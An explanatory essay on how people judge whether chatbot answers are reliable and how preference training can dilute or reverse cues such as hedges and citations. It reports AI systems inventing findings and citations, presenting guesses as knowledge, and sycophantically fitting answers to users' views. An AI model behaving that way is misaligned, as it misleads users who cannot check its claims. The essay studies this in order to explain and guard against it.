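# Rules of thumb for spotting unreliable AI answers, and how training can turn them against the user

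## Unreliable answers, the cues people read, and how chat models are trained

AI chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in fluent prose, and some of those answers are wrong. Most users cannot check every claim, so they judge an answer by how sure it sounds, whether it names a source, how long it is, and whether they get the same answer when they ask again. Researchers studied how people make similar judgements about eyewitnesses, advisers and websites long before chatbots existed. But developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of earlier answers, so training can change the features that users rely on.

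Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a paper on poetry and environmental change that he wrote with Kirsten Jack in 2018. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol and studied the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. They did not measure memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also got the year wrong.

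A reader who had not written the paper would have had to judge the answer by other cues. The paper exists, and the journal is real. The prose had the confident tone of an abstract, and it included a precise percentage, which, as Illingworth remarks, makes a sentence feel checked.

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus argues that most of the ways people usually decide whether to believe a stranger's claim fail with chatbots. It is hard to judge a chatbot's authority because its reliability varies with the topic and the wording of the question, and developers keep changing the system. Testing it on familiar topics can also mislead. ChatGPT could give Magnus a pretty good account of a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and then a terrible one of an obscure but closely related thesis. Checking several sources takes time, and their agreement means little if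 they are all one chatbot asked several times. Implausible content can reveal a mistake, as when ChatGPT listed Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis among the namesakes of the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", but a claim that sounds plausible may still be a guess.

The remaining cue is style. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, because they picked up the language while learning the subject. A language model picks up the language from text, so it can write in an expert style whether or not the content is right. Magnus's examples date from 2023, and his wider claim that a chatbot cannot be an authority on anything looks too strong now that many chatbots can search the web. Illingworth himself has almost stopped seeing invented references. The point about style has held up better, since the invented memory finding reads as well as a true one would.

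### Four kinds of unreliability

A factual error is a false claim, like the wrong year in Illingworth's summary. Web search and built-in filters reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, attributes their persistence to the way models generate text, by predicting likely next words. Human misinformation has different causes, and researchers look for them in bias, motivated reasoning or the intention to deceive. Readers used to asking what a doubtful source stands to gain will therefore find that question little help with AI answers.

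A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a much-used research archive, warns in its *Important notice* of invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and platforms. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two of the names, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository, which both sound like things a humanitarian archive would hold. The ICRC also assures readers that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding the material, which suggests that some people suspected the archive before the chatbot.

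An unsupported citation refers to a real work that does not back the claim attached to it. The 27% finding is an example. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose court filing cited real cases but included quotations that did not exist. When he learned this, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally.

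Citations to real works that do not support the claim are harder to catch than fabricated ones. A catalogue search will often expose a work that does not exist, but somebody has to read a real one to find the mismatch, which can be slight. Illingworth says the problem he now sees is overclaiming, where a summary turns a correlation into a cause or presents a study's stated limitation as its key finding. He cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts, in which most of the ten models generalised more broadly than the texts did.

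The remaining kind is a guess presented as knowledge. The guess may be true, but the answer is at fault because it lacks a hedge, meaning wording such as "I think" or "possibly" that lowers a speaker's commitment to a claim. The ICRC complains that chatbots always produce an answer, even when the historical record doesn't contain one. Current models do sometimes decline, but a reader who gets an invented detail instead of "no record found" can't tell that the information is missing from the record.

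### Cues and rules of thumb

A cue is a visible feature of an answer, such as a hedge or a citation, that readers use to judge how reliable it is. A rule of thumb, or folk heuristic, links a cue to a judgement, as in "doubt answers without sources". People learn these rules from experience or hearsay.

Readers can use the same cue lazily or carefully. *Shortcuts to trust* (Ross Arguedas, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2023) used interviews and focus groups with 232 people in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States to study how they judge online news from unfamiliar outlets. One British participant said of a search result, "That's got lots of figures, so that seems reliable." Others valued figures because they could scrutinise them. By the first participant's rule, the invented 27% would make the answer seem more reliable.

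*Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online* (Metzger and Flanagin, 2015) groups the many credibility cues found in studies of websites by where they come from: the site (professional design, no broken links), the author (credentials, reputation) or the message itself (citations, a recent date, clear writing, depth). In a chat window, site and author cues mostly can't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones, because every answer appears in the same layout, from the same company, with no named author. The reader has to judge the answer by the message alone, all of which the model wrote.

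Popular advice about AI text often explains how to tell that a machine wrote something, for example by its favourite words or frequent dashes. Chatbot users already know where their answers came from, and to judge reliability they need signs that the text is right or wrong. Style is little help with that, since a machine can write a true sentence full of dashes. Brinsa makes the same point about legal writing, where a detector can raise a question about who wrote a brief but can't settle what the law says.

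People rely on rules of thumb because checking answers takes time. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking one figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it perhaps ten. Even at two minutes each, fifteen claims would take half an hour to check. Judging the content without looking at sources takes knowledge, and people often turn to a chatbot because they lack it.

In *Making sense of credibility on the Web* (2007), the communication researcher Miriam Metzger included both considerations in a model of how people judge web pages. Readers who take the model's analytic route weigh a wide range of cues about the author, message and medium. Those who take the quick route, which Metzger calls heuristic, glance at the surface or trust a gut feeling. The choice of route depends on motivation, which rises with the consequences of being wrong, and ability, which covers knowledge,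 training and time. The idea comes from the psychology of persuasion, where Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) write that people tend to take the quick route unless they are both motivated and able to think carefully. Illingworth was both, but someone unfamiliar with his paper might have cared just as much about the truth and still been unable to see the error.

In practice people mix the two. Metzger and Flanagin report a survey of 3,991 American adults who said they both double-checked facts and went with their gut. In other studies they review, internet users said they verified what they found only "rarely" to "occasionally", and by whatever method took the least effort. But Metzger and Flanagin also point to growing evidence that simple rules can work as well as laborious ones. Simple rules can only do so while the cues they rely on still correlate with the truth.

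Making answers easier to verify helps up to a point. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people used a health chatbot that gave them false information. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the answer, some could choose whether to click it, and some had neither. Nearly half of those given the choice verified the information. Trust fell only among participants who clicked, not among those who only saw the icon. However, some of those who clicked had chosen to do so and may have been warier from the start.

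### Confident speakers and their records

Psychologists have long studied a rule of thumb people use to judge human advice, called the confidence heuristic, which is to assume that the more confident speaker is better informed. The rule has some basis in everyday life, since confidence and accuracy often go together, if only weakly. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) varied the two independently. In the study, 184 participants, most of them students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, and better estimates gave them a better chance at a $100 prize. Each participant had a fictional adviser who was either very sure (95% confident on average) or unsure (30%), and who was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight after each of these five.

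When people could see the advisers' track records, confidence made inaccurate advisers less credible and accurate ones more credible. The confident but inaccurate adviser got the lowest credibility score, 2.23, compared with 2.84 for the unsure adviser who was wrong just as often. Among accurate advisers, the confident one scored 4.00 and the unsure one 3.67. People were rewarding calibration, the agreement between the confidence a speaker expresses and the share of their answers that are correct.

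In a second experiment with 377 people, some participants never learned whether their adviser was right. They rated accurate and inaccurate advisers as equally accurate, and relied on the advisers' confidence instead. On average, they moved 93% of the way from their own estimate to a sure adviser's figure, and 60% of the way to an unsure adviser's. How far they moved did not depend on whether the advice was correct.

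Other participants could give up one prize-draw ticket per photograph to see the record, and they did so about 22% of the time. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% chose feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a sure adviser. The sure adviser also moved participants' estimates further, so confidence made people believe the adviser more and check the record less. Among participants who chose feedback, the adviser's confidence had no effect on their estimates, but this comparison is only a rough one because participants decided for themselves whether to get feedback.

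Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually doesn't find out whether the answer was right, or finds out only by spending minutes checking. The experimental result may not apply here, since students guessing weights from a percentage are doing something very different from people reading paragraphs of prose. But the experiments do show that false confidence benefits the speaker as long as the listener doesn't discover it.

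### From base model to assistant

A chat model's confident tone, hedges and citations come from a training process with several stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the standard version.

Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. All later training is called post-training.

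In the next stage, imitation, the developers train the model to produce answers like the good ones people have written for a set of prompts. The resulting model follows instructions in roughly the desired style and format. But good example answers are expensive, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer.

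Developers collect preference data by showing annotators a prompt with two answers and asking them to pick one. Each record holds the prompt, the winner and the loser. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which somebody asked who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that positions can change and that it is good to verify with the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct at the time but was also longer, hedged and more courteous. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice.

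A reward model takes in many thousands of such records and learns to give any answer a score, *r*. In the usual formulation the scores must make the recorded choices probable, under the rule

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to pick either, and if one leads by 2 points, a person would pick it about 88% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score on its own doesn't measure quality.

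The last stage is reinforcement learning. It takes in the imitation-trained model, a supply of prompts and the reward model. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from where it started:

objective = average score − τ × (distance from the starting model),

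where τ sets how strong the penalty is. The result is the assistant that users meet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the name for training on a reward that comes from human judgements in this way.

Developers also use variations on this method. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model. Other methods use an AI model instead of a person to compare answers, or base the reward on results that a program can verify.

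## The rules of thumb people report using

Researchers have mostly learned about chatbot users' rules of thumb by asking users to describe them. For *College Students’ Credibility Assessments of GenAI-Generated Information for Academic Tasks*, Choi, Bak and colleagues interviewed 25 US college students, 17 of whom were studying information science. The interviews took place between April and June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out. They asked the students to recall using ChatGPT or a similar tool for their studies and to explain what had made an answer seem good or bad.

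Choi and colleagues sorted the replies into five rules. Some students trusted ChatGPT because other people did, and one said that LinkedIn posts by regular users made its answers feel correct. Some compared an answer with Google, a professor or a classmate, and believed it if the two agreed. Students who knew the subject judged an answer by whether it matched what they already thought. If a task had fixed requirements, students checked for unmet ones, such as code that failed in a validator or text that missed the grading criteria. Several asked the same question in different words and took a similar answer as a good sign.

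The students also mentioned ten cues. Seven are in the answer itself: references, facts, code, clichés, tone, length and presentation. The other three are the model's version, the type of interface and how the interface looks. "Tone" here meant how natural and human the writing sounded, not how sure it sounded. ChatGPT usually gave no sources at the time, and one student said sources would have helped in judging whether to trust it. Another always checked references, because ChatGPT had invented websites and people.

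The students applied these rules more carefully to homework and research than to casual questions. One wouldn't check information about cooking, and another said they probably wouldn't check if they were in a hurry. This fits Metzger's model of web credibility, in which careful judgement depends on motivation and ability.

### Going by how the answer reads

Many people say they catch errors by noticing that something looks wrong. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online between December 2024 and January 2025, using mostly open questions. Nearly all of them lived in Germany or Switzerland, and 187 used chatbots. Of these users, 68% said they had met hallucinations, meaning plausible but false output. Of that group, 58% (about four in ten of all the chatbot users) had recognised the hallucinations by poor content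 quality. This category covered answers that contradicted common sense, answers that were inconsistent, and answers that the person knew to be wrong.

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, give more detail on what looks wrong to people. In autumn 2025 they asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university in Abu Dhabi how they identify hallucinations, and got 96 usable comments. A little over half of the comments described judging by feel, and the rest described some kind of check. Slightly less than half of the comments about feel said the answer was illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Nearly a fifth were complaints about what the answer covered, for instance that it was trivial, far too long, too general or beside the point. Other comments mentioned missing evidence, or a model that repeated itself. One student could make several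 comments, so these shares don't show how many students use each rule.

People also trust familiar claims more. For *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang observed 27 people aged 19 to 80 in the summer and autumn of 2024. The participants thought aloud as they used Google, ChatGPT and the voice assistant Alexa to find out whether the herb St John's wort works against depression, and then to research a health question of their own. About half mentioned familiarity as a reason for trust. One trusted an answer because "it's echoing what I saw already". This is a sensible reason if the earlier source was sound and independent, but Wardle and colleagues point out that people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before, even a false one (the illusory truth effect).

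A chatbot can also give users confirmation that they then rely on. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, observed and interviewed 30 adults aged 18 to 39 between June and August 2023. Each used both Google and Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot that cited web pages, to advise a friend who was thinking of buying an expensive detox kit. They then repeated the exercise on a topic they chose from a list of ten. On Google, 25 participants judged the content by its plausibility or their own knowledge, and 27 did so on Bing Chat. Sixteen showed confirmation bias, favouring information that suited what they already believed. One woman who opposed giving Ritalin to children asked the chatbot about the drug's side effects, then cited them as her reason for advising against it.

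### Sources and second opinions

People most often check an AI answer by looking for more information online. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. The sample was chosen to match the adult population on gender, age, race and education. Respondents rated how often they took each of seven steps to verify an answer. After searching online, the most common steps were reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and reading what other people had said on the internet. Respondents were least likely to compare several chatbots or ask the chatbot for a confidence rating.

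The engineering students in Abu Dhabi also checked answers outside the chatbot more often than they asked it follow-up questions. Of their comments about checking, 70% described using another source, such as lecture slides, or running the code. The other 30% described asking the same model the question again, or asking it for more detail, a source or its level of confidence. One student thought the model was guessing if its answer changed each time they asked.

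Dabran-Zivan and colleagues observed how people's checking changed when they moved from a search engine to a chatbot. On Google, all 30 participants consulted at least three sources. On Bing Chat, half clicked the chatbot's links, mainly to see whether its summary matched the page. This is a narrower check than seeing whether independent sources agree, because the chatbot chose the pages. It would catch a claim that the cited page doesn't support, but not a faithful summary of an unreliable page.

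Twelve participants judged the chatbot by the names of its sources. One computer science student thought less of it because it cited news sites when he wanted scientific ones. Nobody asked the chatbot why it had picked its sources or how expert they were, although the researchers had shown everyone how in an introductory session.

Links can reassure people who never open them. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 in March 2025. One said that a link makes it seem like the system "actually went in and did research", and another said they probably wouldn't check a source if they were in a rush. In the health study, two-thirds of participants worried that ChatGPT cited no sources. Both ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above its search results) now link to sources, and Wardle and colleagues expect that the same interviews would sound very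 different today.

People also say they adjust their caution to the subject. A quarter of the users in Ryser and colleagues' survey described checking more when a mistake would matter more. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 42% for games and role-play. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the experiments on AI advice in June 2026 and found none that had varied the subject to see whether people really do this.

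In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US chatbot users a screenshot of one answer, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the possible answers were wrong. People rated the medical answers slightly less accurate than the others on a five-point scale, and this caution lowered their trust in correct medical answers as much as in wrong ones.

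### What each rule assumes

A rule of thumb works only if certain assumptions about the system that wrote the answer are true. Users seldom state these assumptions, so the ones below are inferences from the rules they described.

| Rule | What the user looks at | What it assumes about the system | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the system because others do | Its reputation | Its overall reputation holds for this question | Neither reading nor checking |
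| Trust a machine over people | The fact that software wrote the answer | Software is more objective than people | Neither reading nor checking |
| Believe what makes sense | Fit with common sense and prior knowledge | Its errors look odd to this reader | Reading |
| Believe natural, well-worded text | Style | It writes better when it is right | Reading |
| Believe an answer that gives its reasons | The explanation | It can't explain a wrong answer convincingly | Reading |
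| Doubt long or padded answers | Length and detail | It pads when it lacks an answer | Reading |
| Doubt short or general answers | Length and detail | It gives detail when it has it | Reading |
| Doubt an answer that hedges | "Possibly", "I'm not sure", apologies | It hedges where it is likely to be wrong | Reading |
| Doubt an answer that doesn't hedge | Missing caveats or opposing views | It sounds sure even when it is wrong | Reading |
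| Trust an answer with sources | Links or references | It used the works it cites | Reading |
| Judge the answer by who it cites | Names of outlets and institutions | It reports those sources faithfully | Reading |
| Ask again | Whether the answer changes | Its guesses vary and its knowledge doesn't | More questions to the same system |
| Ask how sure it is | The confidence it states | It can tell when it is likely to be wrong | More questions to the same system |
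| Open the cited source | Match between answer and page | It chose sound, representative pages | Outside check |
| Look elsewhere | Agreement with a book, website or expert | It doesn't share its errors with the other source | Outside check |
| Try it out | Whether the code runs or the sum comes out | Its errors show up in the test | Outside check |

Most of the rules need only reading, so they are quick to use.

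### Rules that contradict each other

Hedging makes some people doubt an answer, while others are suspicious when it's missing. Several young Americans whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said they would take a low-confidence label as a sign to do more research of their own. Some of the engineering students asked the model how confident it was, which is only useful if they would treat a low figure as a reason for doubt. They also complained of a model that contradicted itself or apologised, which Shoufan and Esmaeil class as low confidence, though it isn't quite the same as hedging.

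Other students in the same group saw confidence as the problem. One wrote that a hallucinated answer often sounds confident but offers no clear evidence, citations or logic. In the health study, 11 of the 27 participants found the answers from Alexa and AI Overviews too brief or too confident, meaning that the answers left out caveats and opposing views.

A reader who followed both rules would have a reason to doubt every answer, hedged or not. The rules rest on different assumptions about the model. People who doubt hedged answers assume that the model hedges where it is likely to be wrong, while those who doubt unhedged answers assume that it sounds sure regardless of what it knows, so a missing caveat means it has left something out.

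None of these studies shows how common either rule is. Some of the 11 participants in the health study complained only about brevity. Shoufan and Esmaeil counted comments rather than people. The survey of 1,000 Americans could have shown this, but it had no question about hedging or tone.

Warren and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect evidence. About four-fifths of the participants saw an answer marked with either high or low confidence. The mark was a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a sentence in the answer, such as one saying that plant experts agree or advising the reader to double-check. People rated the high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and the low-confidence ones 3.62, so on average a sign of doubt made them believe an answer slightly less. The average doesn't show how many people reacted the other way, and three of the four formats were additions to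 the screen, which readers may treat differently from a "possibly" in the text.

People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Different interviewees took "85% confident" to mean the chance that the answer was correct, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. Some changed their interpretation during the interview. Two interviewees who didn't doubt confident answers would still have treated an answer marked 85% very differently. One assumed that a confident system had already verified the answer, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that." The other would have used the figure to decide how much research to do.

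The rules about length also conflict. A student in Choi and colleagues' study found ChatGPT's long replies frustrating, while people in the health study complained that answers were too short. The engineering students distrusted both excessive detail and vagueness. People also disagree about explanations. A student in the 2023 interviews found ChatGPT very credible when it explained why it had done something, but one in Abu Dhabi listed "over explaining something simple, using big words" among the signs of a hallucination.

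One of Choi and colleagues' five rules is that an answer is more credible when it matches the reader's beliefs. But a participant in the health study had noticed that ChatGPT leans towards whatever conclusion a follow-up question already contains, and some engineering students counted a model that "agrees with everything you say" as a warning sign. This tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, undermines the rule, since the model may have fitted its answer to an opinion the user revealed.

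People even disagree about whether a machine-written answer deserves more trust. Twelve of Dabran-Zivan and colleagues' 30 participants trusted the chatbot because they considered machines more objective than people. "This technology knows everything," one said. "What do I know compared to it?" In the health study, almost two-thirds of participants wanted to check things themselves or to know that a person had been involved. One participant scrolled past Google's AI Overview because Google's AI had once recommended eating rocks.

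### What users can't report

The interview studies can show which rules people use, but they are a poor guide to how many people use each one because their samples are small and lean heavily towards students. Choi and colleagues interviewed only students, Shoufan and Esmaeil's respondents all came from one degree programme, and 20 of Dabran-Zivan and colleagues' 30 participants were undergraduates. Wardle and colleagues recruited through acquaintances, and 20 of their 27 participants had a degree. Two of the studies also date from 2023, when many participants were new to chatbots. The large American survey avoids most of these problems, but its respondents could only choose from a fixed list of answers.

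People's accounts of their own habits are unreliable too. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% of users said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, compared with 14 out of 1,000 people in the American survey. Different questions may explain part of the gap, since the Americans were rating seven specific steps. But Ryser and colleagues found that some people who said they always verified also admitted to relying uncritically on the chatbot's summaries. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues saw a similar inconsistency when they interviewed people and watched them use Google. In the interviews, 26 of the 30 said that an author's expertise mattered, but only four had paid attention to who the author was during the tasks.

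Experiments have done little to fill this gap, because most record whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they suspected it. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies and mark only two as examining scepticism and six as examining verification. A person may suspect an answer and follow it anyway, or reject it without finding the error, so the final decision doesn't show which rule they used.

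The hardest problem is that people can describe only the errors they noticed. Nearly a quarter of the engineering students' comments about hallucination problems concerned wrong or non-existent sources. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect this is because a missing source is easy to confirm, while spotting flawed reasoning takes expertise. When a rule fails, the user gets no signal and may go on recommending it. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 14% of users weren't sure whether they had ever met a hallucination. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

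Most people are less doubtful about their own judgement. In the American survey, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy, and 19% said they had received no false answers in the past 30 days. Some of that 19% may have been lucky or asked easy questions. But when Warren and colleagues showed other users from the same online panel an answer for at least 30 seconds, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average, and wrong ones at 3.63. One of the wrong answers gave the usual starting dose of the blood-pressure drug as 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct amount.

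## When a cue carries information and when it reverses

Some chatbot users doubt answers that hedge, and others doubt answers that don't. Which rule works depends on whether the chatbot hedges more often when it is wrong or when it is right. The same is true of citations, length or any other cue.

The likelihood ratio of a cue compares the two frequencies:

likelihood ratio = (share of wrong answers that have the cue) / (share of right answers that have it).

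A reader also needs some idea of how often the chatbot is wrong overall. The sums are simplest with odds, meaning the number of wrong answers for each right one. If 200 answers out of 1,000 are wrong, the odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Then, by Bayes' theorem,

odds that an answer with the cue is wrong = overall odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio above 1 makes the cue a warning, because an answer that has it is more likely to be wrong than the average answer. A ratio of 1 means the cue carries no information, and a ratio below 1 makes it a reassurance. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, so odds of 0.75 become 0.75/1.75, or 43%. Doctors use the same calculation to interpret diagnostic tests.

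### An invented example

A hypothetical chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, so the odds that an answer is wrong are 200 to 800, or 0.25. At first it hedges 60 of the wrong answers (30%) and 80 of the right ones (10%), a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying 0.25 by 3 gives odds of 0.75, so 43% of the hedged answers are wrong. Of the 860 unhedged answers, 140 are wrong, or 16%. All the figures here are invented, and the ratio for real hedges has to be measured.

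Then the developers train the chatbot further, and it hedges 90% of its answers, right and wrong alike. It now hedges 180 wrong answers and 720 right ones, so an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong whether or not it is hedged.

After another round of training, the chatbot hedges on 80 wrong answers and 560 right ones, so 12.5% of hedged answers are wrong, compared with 33% of unhedged ones. This could happen if training encouraged caveats on, for example, medical questions that the chatbot usually gets right, while it kept answering obscure factual questions without caveats.

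| | At first | Nearly everything hedged | Hedges mostly on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers (wrong / right) | 60 / 80 | 180 / 720 | 80 / 560 |
| Unhedged answers (wrong / right) | 140 / 720 | 20 / 80 | 120 / 240 |
| Likelihood ratio of a hedge | 3 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 43% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Unhedged answers that are wrong | 16% | 20% | 33% |
| Rule that works | Doubt hedged answers | Neither | Doubt unhedged answers |

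The cue is first diluted, which means it becomes equally common on right and wrong answers and no longer helps the reader tell them apart. Eventually it inverts and points the opposite way from what the reader's rule assumes. Whether a cue has inverted therefore depends on the rule. For a reader who had always doubted unhedged answers, for example, the rule has only now started to work.

A rule is useful if it finds more errors than checking the same number of answers at random. At first, a user who checks the 140 hedged answers finds 60 errors, while 140 random answers would contain about 28. After the last round of training, the same user checks 640 hedged answers and finds 80 errors, while 640 random answers would contain 128, so following the rule is now worse than checking at random.

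Even at first, when the rule works best, it misses 140 of the 200 errors because they carry no hedge, and more than half of the hedged answers are right. A likelihood ratio of 3 is a reason to check a hedged answer, but a weak reason to reject it and an even weaker reason to accept answers without a hedge.

Readers can combine cues by multiplying their ratios. If a missing source had a ratio of 2, a hedged, unsourced answer would have odds of being wrong of 0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5, or a 60% chance. This assumes that the two cues occur independently among wrong answers and also among right ones. If the chatbot tends to leave out sources when it hedges, the reader is counting much of the same evidence twice.

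### When the error rate changes

The overall error rate can change while the cue stays equally informative. Suppose a better chatbot still hedges 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, but gets only 20 answers in 1,000 wrong. About 6% of its hedged answers are then wrong, compared with under 2% of its unhedged ones. Hedged answers still deserve more doubt than unhedged ones, but hardly anyone needs this rule for casual questions.

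Now suppose the user moves to an obscure subject where half of the answers are wrong. With the same ratio of 3, 75% of hedged answers are wrong, and so are 44% of unhedged ones. The hedges work as they did before, but the rule is now dangerous. Someone who learned on easy questions that unhedged answers are fairly safe would accept a wrong one almost half the time.

Experimental results need the same care. Warren and colleagues made half of their possible answers wrong, which works for comparing people's reactions but is a much higher error rate than many users encounter. A likelihood ratio carries over from one error rate to another more easily than a percentage of wrong answers does, but it may still shift, because a better model makes different mistakes from a worse one and may hedge them more or less often.

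Training can dilute a cue while also making a chatbot more accurate. If a chatbot hedged right and wrong answers equally often but was wrong only 5% of the time, 5% of its unhedged answers would be wrong, compared with 16% for the original chatbot. Users would be better off despite losing the cue. An evaluation of a round of training should therefore consider the error rate as well as the effect on cues.

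### How much a cue tells and how much readers rely on it

The arithmetic so far concerns only the chatbot. Readers have their own beliefs about what a cue means, and those beliefs may not change when the cue's meaning does. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model separates what a cue indicates from how people interpret it. In the model, people use a set of cues to judge something they can't observe, such as whether a person is outgoing or an answer is true. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes each cue as having a validity, which is how well it tracks the hidden fact, and a utilization, which is how the judge uses it.

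Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, build a similar model for people judging AI systems. For a good judgement, the system must offer cues that are relevant and available, and the person must detect them and give them the right weight. Each of these can fail separately. The quality of a system's training data would be a relevant cue, but users often can't see it. If the developer does publish it, users may not notice the link. A person may also give heavy weight to a cue that has no connection with how well the system works. One of the paper's examples is a human-like manner, which tends to increase trust even though a developer can give it to any system, good or bad.

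The paper proposes this model without testing it, but the advice experiments by Sah and colleagues show the last failure. In those experiments, confidence did not predict accuracy, yet participants who never saw a track record still relied on it.

In the invented example, a reader who learned the rule at the beginning expects 16% of unhedged answers to be wrong. By the end, 33% are wrong, and the reader is most comfortable with the answers that most need checking. The reader's judgement feels no different, because the answers look the same and the reader can't see that the errors are now distributed differently.

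*Represented but misread* points out that researchers can only infer the weight human judges give a cue by looking at their judgements. Asking people which rules they follow is therefore a poor substitute for varying a cue and measuring how their trust changes.

### Why some cues last

Economists have a theory of when a cue stays informative even though people have an incentive to fake it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers an employer who can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them. The employer can see some things that applicants can't change, which Spence calls indices. The employer can also see what he calls signals, such as education, which applicants can change by spending money or effort. Nearly every cue in a chatbot's answer is a signal in this sense, because training can alter it.

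A signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less. In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 unit and the others 2. Getting *y* units of education costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least *y*\* units of education belongs to the more productive group, and pays them 2 instead of 1.

Say *y*\* is 1.5. A less productive worker who got the education would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they can have without it, so they don't get it. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they do. The employer's belief is therefore true, although education in this example makes nobody more productive. The same is true for any *y*\* between 1 and 2. But if education cost everyone *y*/2, all the workers would get it, and the employer could learn nothing from it.

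An exact page reference from a human writer is a signal of this kind. A writer with the book open can give one easily, but one who hasn't read it must make up the number and risk embarrassment. A language model uses about as much computation to generate a real page number as an invented one. For the reference to remain a good sign, something else has to discourage false ones, such as training that penalises a reference more heavily when it is false. That requires a person or program to check the references.

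In Spence's model, employers also learn how productive people are some time after hiring them, and revise their beliefs. If a signal stopped predicting productivity, employers would eventually stop relying on it. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, so this correction is much weaker for them.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened when AI removed the effort behind a real signal. On Freelancer.com, people apply for small coding jobs with a short written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they engaged with the job post, and used click data to estimate how long each one took to prepare.

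Before chatbots, scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring helped an applicant as much as cutting their price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because better-tailored proposals took more time, and workers who spent more time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The differences in time were tiny, since the average application took about a minute and a half.

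In April 2023 the platform introduced an AI tool for writing proposals. Proposals written with it in the later period averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 before chatbots, and among them a higher score went with less time spent. Across all proposals in the later period, scores varied more than before but no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job with five stars. Dilution can therefore be hard to spot, because the cue still seems to distinguish one text from another.

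Employers gave the proposals less weight, but they still valued a typical step up in score as much as a price cut of about $15. In lens-model terms, validity had fallen to roughly zero, while utilization had fallen by less than half. The completion figures cover only people who got the job, 1,659 of them in the later period, so a weak connection between score and completion could have gone unnoticed. In a simulation of the earlier market without proposals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

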